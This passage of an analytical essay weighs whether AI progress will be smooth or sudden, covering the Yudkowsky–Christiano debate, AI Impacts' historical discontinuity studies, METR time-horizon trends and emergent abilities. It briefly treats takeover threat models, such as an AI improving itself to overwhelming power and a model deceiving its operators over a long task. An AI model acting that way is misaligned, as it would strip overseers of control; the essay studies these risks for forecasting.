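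One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but he lists a few that could have come years earlier, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. It resisted people for more than a century and a half, which supports his point, but the proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI, whereas Byrnes had expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine. If AI can help to solve problems like that one, it may also help to find the new method, and the discovery would then be part of a continuous process of AI speeding up AI research. Byrnes replies that he would still worry most about what happened after the discovery.

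Another objection comes from Christiano, who bets that people will adopt a new method while it is still slightly worse than the old one, which would prevent a jump. Byrnes thinks language models make this unlikely. They gained their abilities quickly by imitating human writing, so a method that has to work everything out for itself will look useless beside them until it is nearly as capable as a person. By then most of the difficult work will be done. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a smooth rise must name something that would hold the new method back at that stage for years, and he can't think of anything.

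*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggests that the possible gain from a better algorithm is smaller. It estimates that a brain performs between $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$ operations in its first 30 years, and argues that artificial networks trained with that much computing already have much of human intelligence. The lower figure averages about $10^{14}$ operations a second, which a good gaming card can manage, so Byrnes's hardware estimate is not absurd. The higher figure would take about a hundred cards. The main disagreement is over how much today's networks lack. If they already do most of what a brain does with a similar amount of computing, a better algorithm can add less.

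Byrnes's figures are guesses about an algorithm that nobody has seen. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance, unlike him, expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. But his view is easier to test than Yudkowsky's, because it would be disproved if language models founded and ran large companies without human help, which he says they will never do.

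### Why the two sides struggled to bet

The arguments for suddenness do lead to different predictions from the smooth view, but mostly about the last stretch.

| Argument | If it is right | If progress is smooth | Either way, until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | One system becomes good at many untrained tasks at once | Abilities spread gradually, with useful early versions | Steady gains on familiar tasks |
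| Thresholds | The time an AI needs to improve itself to overwhelming power drops from "never" to days or months | That time is long at first and then shortens steadily | People drive most AI progress |
| Markets and regulation | A little-used prototype becomes decisive while output grows normally | AI earns trillions and growth speeds up first | Some profitable products and ordinary growth |
| New method | An obscure method overtakes language models within two years | Language models keep leading, or a rival overtakes them early | Language models keep improving |

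Yudkowsky told Christiano that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. He added that the decisive technology might make little difference on tasks people were already measuring, then improve much faster on tasks few had thought to test.

Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as a leap. Matthew Barnett, a commenter quoted by Alexander, showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of predicting text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's new abilities from that trend, and that a trend continues only if somebody finds the next good idea before the last one stops producing gains. These claims can all be true, so GPT-3 could not settle whether AI progress is smooth or sudden.

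Christiano found this frustrating. He thought Yudkowsky kept claiming vindication from events such as AlphaGo without having said beforehand what he expected, so he offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI, science or technology. He suggested, for example, betting that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that this would look like the world Christiano expected. But as Christiano told him, "you don't get to win until doom", so only Christiano could ever collect on the bet.

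Bets on unlikely events are fairer, but they settle disagreements slowly. Christiano imagined eight separate surprises, each of which he thought 4% likely and Yudkowsky 12%. If none happened, an observer should shift the odds towards Christiano by a factor of two. If one happened, the observer should shift them towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about one and a half. Neither shift is large enough to change a firm opinion.

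Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one clear difference between their forecasts, over whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. Christiano first said less than 4%, then 8% after looking at past papers. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard, solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, so the result favours him by a factor of at least two. But the bet was more about how fast AI would improve at mathematics than about whether it would jump, and a Google DeepMind system had missed a gold medal by one point the year before.

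## How often other technologies have jumped

Both sides of the debate argue from past technologies. Yudkowsky points to the first nuclear reactor, and Christiano points to cars, computers and solar panels. Examples chosen to support an argument can't show how common jumps are, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated March 2021) measured progress in many technologies the same way.

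### How AI Impacts chose and measured its cases

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. The suggestions came from friends and readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, a search for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public offer to pay for good examples. The researchers then looked for a measure that each technology should have affected. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, they used the pounds of cotton a person could clean in a day. They excluded measures that nobody cares about and measures that someone could contrive just to show a jump. They left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished, and dropped many others for lack of data.

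For each new record, the researchers worked out what trend an observer would have drawn at the time. They nearly always chose a straight line or an exponential, and took its slope from the average progress between two earlier records. After one surprising record they kept the old trend, but after two in a row they assumed a faster period had begun. A technology that speeds up permanently can therefore count as one or two jumps before the researchers switch to the new trend.

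Many of the jumps this method finds are not very surprising, because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to support a firm forecast. So a researcher also judged, without a formal test, whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if it did.

### Ten clear jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to a century or more. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those were equal to at least a century. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The 14 jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

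One of the group's researchers, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, described the ten events and their likely causes.

| Event | What jumped | Size of the jump | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 years | Egypt built four still taller pyramids within about a century |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 years | A celebrated engineer wanted a giant ship, which then lost money |
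| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years | One promoter led five attempts to lay a cable |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years | The first cable had failed within weeks |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 years | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
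| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 years | Several teams were competing for a newspaper's prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 years | Engineers had a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 years | Physicists had only recently discovered fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 years | Only a very fast missile can travel that far |
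| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 years | Researchers had found a new class of materials the year before |

The sizes of some of these jumps depend heavily on the assumed trend. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more against the usual lines and exponentials, but none against a hyperbola, which fits the data better. If ships in general followed the same hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time. All ten trends that looked linear at some dates and exponential at others contained a jump, compared with about half of the 20 trends that kept one shape. So some of the 88 jumps probably result from a badly chosen curve.

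The data have errors too. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), which covers one of the smooth cases, has carried a warning about uncorrected mistakes since January 2023, though the group thinks its conclusion still holds. Grace expected many small corrections to the investigation but said she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

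### A clear jump: nuclear weapons

The usual measure of an explosive is the weight of TNT that would do the same work as one unit of it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from around 0.5 on this scale to around 2, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. At the old rate, that much progress would have taken

$$500 \times \log_2\left(\frac{4500}{2}\right) \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}.$$

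With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Other choices of trend give more than 3,000 years, and no plausible choice eliminates the jump.

The first nuclear weapons were clearly not much cheaper than TNT as a source of explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Including development, the first nine bombs cost an average of $111,000 per ton. These figures are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the other parts of an ordinary bomb.

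Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considered two reasons why value for money might improve more smoothly than power per weight. One, which resembles Christiano's argument, is that people start a project as soon as it is worth its cost, before it can become a great bargain. Grace rejected this explanation for nuclear weapons because nobody had earlier considered building them and decided they were too expensive. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* reports that physicists mostly did not believe such weapons were possible until around 1939. Within a few years the United States was spending heavily on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

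Her other explanation was that people search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, and usually find many small ones. She thought the nuclear case somewhat supported this. But she also noted that one plane can carry a nuclear bomb, while delivering the same explosive energy with ordinary bombs takes a whole fleet and its crews. The full cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of explosive energy did not. If so, progress jumped on the measure closer to what an air force wants, which would be evidence against the view that competition makes progress smooth on whatever people value.

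Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's reactor analogy concerns a single pile of uranium going from almost inert to highly reactive. Bombs, however, became thousands of times more powerful mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The 7,000-year figure is therefore not evidence that self-improving AI would have a critical point.

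### An expected jump that never came: penicillin

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no sudden fall in American syphilis deaths worth ten or more years of progress, even though people often describe penicillin as a breakthrough that transformed medicine almost overnight. The largest sudden fall was worth five years of progress and came in about 1940. That was too early for penicillin to explain it, because two years later the country still had only enough of its own penicillin to treat ten patients. American companies began to mass-produce the drug between 1942 and 1944, and it quickly became the standard treatment for syphilis.

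Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the biggest single change, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress at the earlier rate. The four-year figure is less reliable because the data begin in 1941, so the earlier trend is based on only three years.

Penicillin's predecessor explains much of this. A course of arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of the patients who finished it. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days, so it cured many more people in practice, though it was no more likely to cure someone who completed the treatment. The arsenic drug, introduced in 1910, had itself been an enormous improvement on mercury, which took years and killed many patients.

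The investigation included two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 helped make deep learning popular, was only a few years ahead of the trend. That trend was based on two years of contests. The best chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. The investigation did not include Go, where Christiano estimated a jump of about ten years.

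### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were much more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, than in measures of a product's overall performance. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in 16 feature trends and 0.3 per trend in six performance trends. None of the jumps in performance equaled a century of progress at the previous rate. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect from Christiano's argument, because buyers pay for overall performance and may not care much about one feature.

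Grace left open whether jumps happened because nobody had been trying, and the evidence from her ten events is mixed. Lack of effort explains the Paris Gun fairly well. Its shells reached 25 miles, while the previous altitude record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile, but the gun was built to shell a distant city, not to reach high altitudes. Lack of effort also fits the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never filled its holds.

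Effort and competition did not prevent jumps in the speed of Atlantic crossings or in the temperatures at which superconductors work. Passenger liners had been getting faster for about eighty years, with a special title for the fastest, and several teams were competing to make the first non-stop flight. The winners still crossed at about four times the speed of the best liner. Researchers had also been finding superconductors that worked at gradually higher temperatures from 1911 until the jump.

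A range threshold explains the flight better. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and planes had become much faster by the time they could fly that far, so sixteen years of gradual improvement entered the transatlantic record all at once.

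Missiles had a similar threshold. A missile that flies mostly without power needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it had to be far faster than any plane. Grace notes that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

Thresholds of this kind could matter for AI. If a task requires several skills at once, success may come suddenly even if each skill has improved smoothly and companies have worked hard on all of them. This supports Yudkowsky's point that people may not be able to predict when one ability will arrive from a steady trend in a measure of something else. But it also supports a version of Christiano's view, because forecasters who track the separate skills may be able to predict the jump.

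The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows that a huge jump can have a modest immediate effect. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the cable lasted six weeks and took more than sixteen hours to transmit a message from Queen Victoria. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found a 2,085-year jump because it chose to measure messages of 140 characters, and it had expected such a narrow measure to make jumps more likely.

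Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in speed. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace suggests expecting more fast progress after a jump, though she made the observation quickly and wanted someone to check it. Part of the link comes from the method, which keeps measuring jumps against the old trend until a new one is established.

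### Steps in the progress of electronic components

Electronic components provide far more data than ships and pyramids. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 hand-picked capabilities, including the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached. They defined the frontier as the best such level to date and counted an advance whenever the frontier improved by a factor of more than about 1.26 between consecutive years with enough data.

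These advances formed 63 episodes, or unbroken runs of years with an advance, and 49 of them (77.8%) lasted a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79.3% of the window's gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a component had improved by exactly 30% every year, it would have had one long episode, and the first year of each window would have supplied only a third of the gain.

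This is a much weaker kind of jump than the ones AI Impacts looked for. A gain of 1.26 times is a third of a doubling. That is eight months of ordinary progress in a technology that doubles every two years, and one month at METR's 89-day doubling time for AI. It would be a ten-year jump only in a field that had been improving by about 2% a year.

The method is also biased towards finding steps. Yearly data make twelve months of gradual improvement look like one step, and a gap in the records can make several years of improvement look like one. Because every window begins with an advance, its first year always has an unusually large gain, so the next two years will tend to show little progress by comparison.

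A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found an advance in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. Suppose that advances of equal size arrived purely at random at this rate, with no progress in between. About 89% of episodes would last one year, and the average share of the gain in the first year of a window would be

$$0.89^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.89 \times 0.11) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.11^2) \approx 0.89.$$

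Both percentages that M'Hamdi and Jeong observed are lower than this. Their results are about what one would expect if moderate improvements simply occurred now and then. They write that they still need to compare their data with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

They also tested whether market conditions help predict an advance. They compared a model that used only the frontier's own history with one that added twenty indicators of product mix, competition between manufacturers and changes in the market. The extra data made the forecasts slightly worse in 15 of the 19 years tested. When the fuller model gave a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. These results don't show that competition has no effect, because the data contain no prices or sales, market share is measured only by a manufacturer's share of catalogue entries, and the test covered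 when advances come rather than how big they are.

Earlier research also found steps. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets, and M'Hamdi and Jeong report that most of them improved in steps, with little progress in between, rather than along a single S-shaped curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets. In that study, a model with irregular steps and waits predicted progress better than smooth curves such as Moore's law, the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

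Sood and colleagues also found that where more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps but with longer waits between them. The smaller steps fit Christiano's view, though the longer waits don't, since he expects rivals to take up improvements sooner. One explanation Sood and colleagues consider is that competing technologies must share limited money and researchers. Their result is about competition between technologies, such as plasma and liquid-crystal screens, rather than between firms, so it is weak evidence about a race in which most of the leading companies are building large language models.

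### From a base rate to a view on AI

AI Impacts' figures don't show that AI has a 32% chance of a large jump, because the technologies were not a random sample. People suggested them because they seemed to have jumped, and the researchers then chose measures that seemed likely to show it. Suppose there are 1,000 comparable trends and AI Impacts examined the 38 that looked most likely to have jumped. The true rate would be 1.2% if none of the others contains a large, clear jump, and 32% if the others jumped as often as those 38. AI Impacts therefore calls its results a loose upper bound. The selection may not have been very effective at picking out jumps, though. Grace reports that the team found many jumps where it had not been looking for them, and she came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed.

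Even with a random sample of technologies, the estimate would depend on whether jumps are counted per year or per record. On average, a trend in the investigation had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1% over a decade. But 1.4% of new records were large, clear jumps, so if AI has ten new records a year, the chance of at least one such jump over a decade is 76%. The two estimates differ so much because records are far more frequent in AI than they were in shipbuilding or architecture. Neither rate includes jumps of a year or two of progress, which fall below AI Impacts' threshold but could still matter in AI.

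The share of progress that comes from jumps is probably a safer guide. Large, clear jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in the average trend, even though the researchers had gone looking for them. Most progress in most technologies came in smaller steps or along trends too unclear to classify. This is a weak reason to expect, as a starting point, that AI will stay near its trend. A jump is still quite possible where an ability depends on a threshold, where nobody has been trying to improve it, or where a discovery makes possible something experts had ruled out.

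## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth

AI developers set new records every few weeks, so AI progress can be tracked at much shorter intervals than progress in ships or explosives. Measures that combine many tests show steady progress with one clear change of speed, in 2024. Scores on single tests have changed much more abruptly.

### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

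The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola. One option used separate straight lines for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for all other models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, even if it is wrong. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to models released before a cutoff date and measured how well it predicted scores over the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test. It also checked whether leaving out a single data point would have changed which curve predicted best.

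The pair of lines did best across three of the four measures:

$$y = \begin{cases} a_0 + b_0 t & \text{for models without reasoning} \\ a_1 + b_1 t & \text{for reasoning models.} \end{cases}$$

The slope $b_1$ was two to three times $b_0$, and the reasoning models also started from a higher level. Reasoning therefore came with both a jump (a one-off step) and a bend (a steeper trend). But within a few months, developers also let models use more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, so the study can't isolate the cause.

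It can't fix the future rate of progress either, because several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well on individual measures.

The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

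### Time horizons from one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The doubling time has shortened. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Its older set of tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the two later periods, so the choice of tasks accounts for some of this shortening.

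The table shows how far each of five leading models departed from the 89-day trend. The last column gives the result of the jump formula for the step from the row above.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (95% interval) | Ahead of trend (+) or behind (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (0.5 to 1.8) | |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | +39 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) | −40 days |
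| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | −57 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | +31 days |

Each of these steps is less than two months off the trend. Small departures are partly to be expected because most of these models helped set the trend, but a one-year jump would still stand out.

The error bars are much wider than the departures from the trend. The interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) spans 3.6 doublings, or about 11 months of progress. All the models attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error, which makes the gaps between their time horizons a little more certain than the horizons themselves. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

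From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. Both models are well above the range of tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that the faster pace wasn't just an illusion created by those tasks. They are all about equally hard for AI, so models crossed that range quickly in 2023 and 2024.

If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached between 2.5 and 4 hours by February 2026, depending on which of METR's GPT-4 estimates is the starting point. The actual trend was faster, and Opus 4.6 was 11 to 15 months ahead of the seven-month pace. That lead built up over many models, and no single release accounts for most of it.

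Some people had expected a jump in this period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement-learning runs could raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR estimated at the time that its horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but had not included any very large jumps, even though several training runs had by then been much bigger than GPT-4's.

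*METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of companies' spending on computing. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

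The 12 hours measured in February and the 27 hours measured in November come from different sets of tasks, so the doubling time of about eight months that they imply is not good evidence that progress slowed sharply. By spring the old set was nearly useless for measuring the best models, because they could do almost everything in it.

The change of tasks also complicates the best available test of a forecast. In January 2026 Cotra extended the trend and predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. In November METR measured 27 hours, very close to her original prediction. Some of that may be luck, but the result was plausible given the trend.

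One possible bias in the doubling time remains untested. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do.

Models have done less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If they later improve at such work, their progress may follow a quite different curve.

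### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. It was much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems, and many people saw it as a sudden leap.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, with its own mix of tests. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos represented about six months of progress on that index in two months, which is a jump of four months by AI Impacts' method. Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had sped up. It was 1.9 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, though the second estimate rests almost entirely on Mythos.

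Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd thought the difference from Anthropic's index might arise because Anthropic's contains more programming and other tasks in which a model works on its own. A commenter on the article offered a simpler explanation, that the outside estimates had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale so that models from OpenAI and Google could appear on the same graph. If so, the two results are consistent, because Anthropic had been behind on the index and Mythos could be a leap for the company while leaving the frontier roughly on trend.

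METR's tasks could not settle this, since the longest took people 30 hours. Todd guessed from the usual relation between the two measures that Mythos had a horizon of about 40 hours, which would put it three months ahead of the 89-day trend.

Todd considers four explanations for the apparent leap. First, it may have been a fluke, helped by Anthropic catching up. Second, Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring progress forward but at a rate it could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times the size. Third, models may have begun to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that help with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI may have sped up Anthropic's research. Todd finds the first two most plausible and doubts the last, because the models available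 beforehand had not made researchers productive enough. Anthropic also credited its human researchers.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the company's earlier trend, which fits the idea that Mythos came from one unusually large training run. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR still found the acceleration in November, though its cause remained uncertain and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on. The 1.9-fold figure is the lower of Anthropic's two estimates from the spring. Mythos now looks more like an early, slightly high point on a steeper trend than an isolated jump.

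### A plateau that did not come

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off:

$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon and $\gamma$ is its ceiling. Ge and colleagues placed the curve's turning point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025.

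A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, so later data can test this date. On the estimates the paper used, the record time horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes in August. If the horizon was between those figures at the turning point, the ceiling was between three and five hours. Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours, so the turning point was wrong.

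Their more elaborate model has not done well so far either. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning, and puts the turning point for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast begins to fall below METR's exponential in July 2026. A few months is a short test, but a logistic curve can at most double after its turning point. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would soon exceed that limit.

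Ge and colleagues offered the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. They acknowledged that they had judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them, and that their main model had more parameters than METR's. Epoch AI guards against overfitting by testing curves on later AI models.

Their explanation of why growth looks exponential is more durable than their dates. Suppose that capability is the product of $k$ technologies, each following its own logistic curve $\sigma$, with turning points spaced $\alpha$ apart:

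$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \frac{d}{dx}\ln f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\bigr).$$

The growth rate on the right is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet levelled off. Capability rises smoothly while one technology takes over from another, but with a fixed set of technologies, growth can only slow down. Faster growth, like that since 2024, requires a new technology. A smooth curve can therefore come from several separate inventions, and past smoothness does not guarantee that the next invention will arrive soon enough to keep the curve smooth. An invention that arrived early, or was unusually large, would appear as a jump.

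### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

An average of many abilities can rise steadily while individual abilities jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps. It called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and then did far better than chance.

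These jumps were between model sizes, not dates. Developers usually trained only a few sizes, each several times larger than the last, so a graph was unlikely to show an ability partly developed.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring created most of the leaps. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they scored the GPT-3 models by how many digits were wrong, performance improved gradually with size. They also found that small models got a few answers right, which earlier tests had been too short to reveal. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent leaps occurred under two scoring rules that give either full credit or none.

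The same thing happens in any task with many steps. If a model completes each step with probability $p$ and cannot repair a mistake, it completes all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 increases its success rate on a 50-step task from 0.5% to about 60%.

| Success on each step | Success on a 50-step task | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
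| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |

In the last column, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can manage. If errors per step kept halving at regular intervals, time horizons should therefore grow exponentially at a steady rate. At one halving every 3.6 months, per-step accuracy would rise from 90% to 99% in about a year, and the model would go from almost never finishing the 50-step task to finishing it more than half the time.

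Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many leaps disappear when the scoring gives partial credit. But all-or-nothing scoring often measures what people care about. A customer who needs a finished program can't use one that is 90% correct, and a model trying to deceive its operators over 50 steps could not make a single mistake. In both cases the leap in useful results is real, even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

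The reply does establish that someone measuring the right thing could have predicted the leap, as with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. But forecasters have to know which skills a task needs, and for a dangerous ability they may not know until a model has it. The simple formula also underestimates models that notice and correct their own mistakes. A model that learned to do this would improve on every long task at once.

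### Office work and puzzle games

Leaps like these were the exception in a study of thousands of real work tasks, described in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). AI was improving quickly but smoothly at most kinds of work. The researchers called this pattern a "rising tide" and contrasted it with the "crashing waves" they had looked for, in which AI would go from useless to excellent at one job after another within a few years.

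MIT FutureTech contrasts this with METR's results, but METR's curves are not especially abrupt either. By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about 14 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about one hour. On a logistic curve through those two points, the horizon would have to double 16 times for success at tasks of a given length to rise from 5% to 95%, which would take nearly five years even at the latest pace.

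The MIT result is more informative about employment than about any one ability. An average across many tasks would rise smoothly even if AI mastered each task suddenly, as long as it mastered them at different times.

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that AI has improved more slowly on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's work. For September 2026, the benchmarks implied that the best model could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

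Naam discusses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some tasks in the data may have been impossible, but neither seems likely to explain a factor of more than a hundred. Requiring 80% success also makes a large difference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* in February that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, when METR's 50% horizon was already many hours.

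Test scores can also rise steadily for a long time while models still fall short of a practical standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When models either pass or fail a standard, the first pass can be a sudden change even if index scores are rising steadily.

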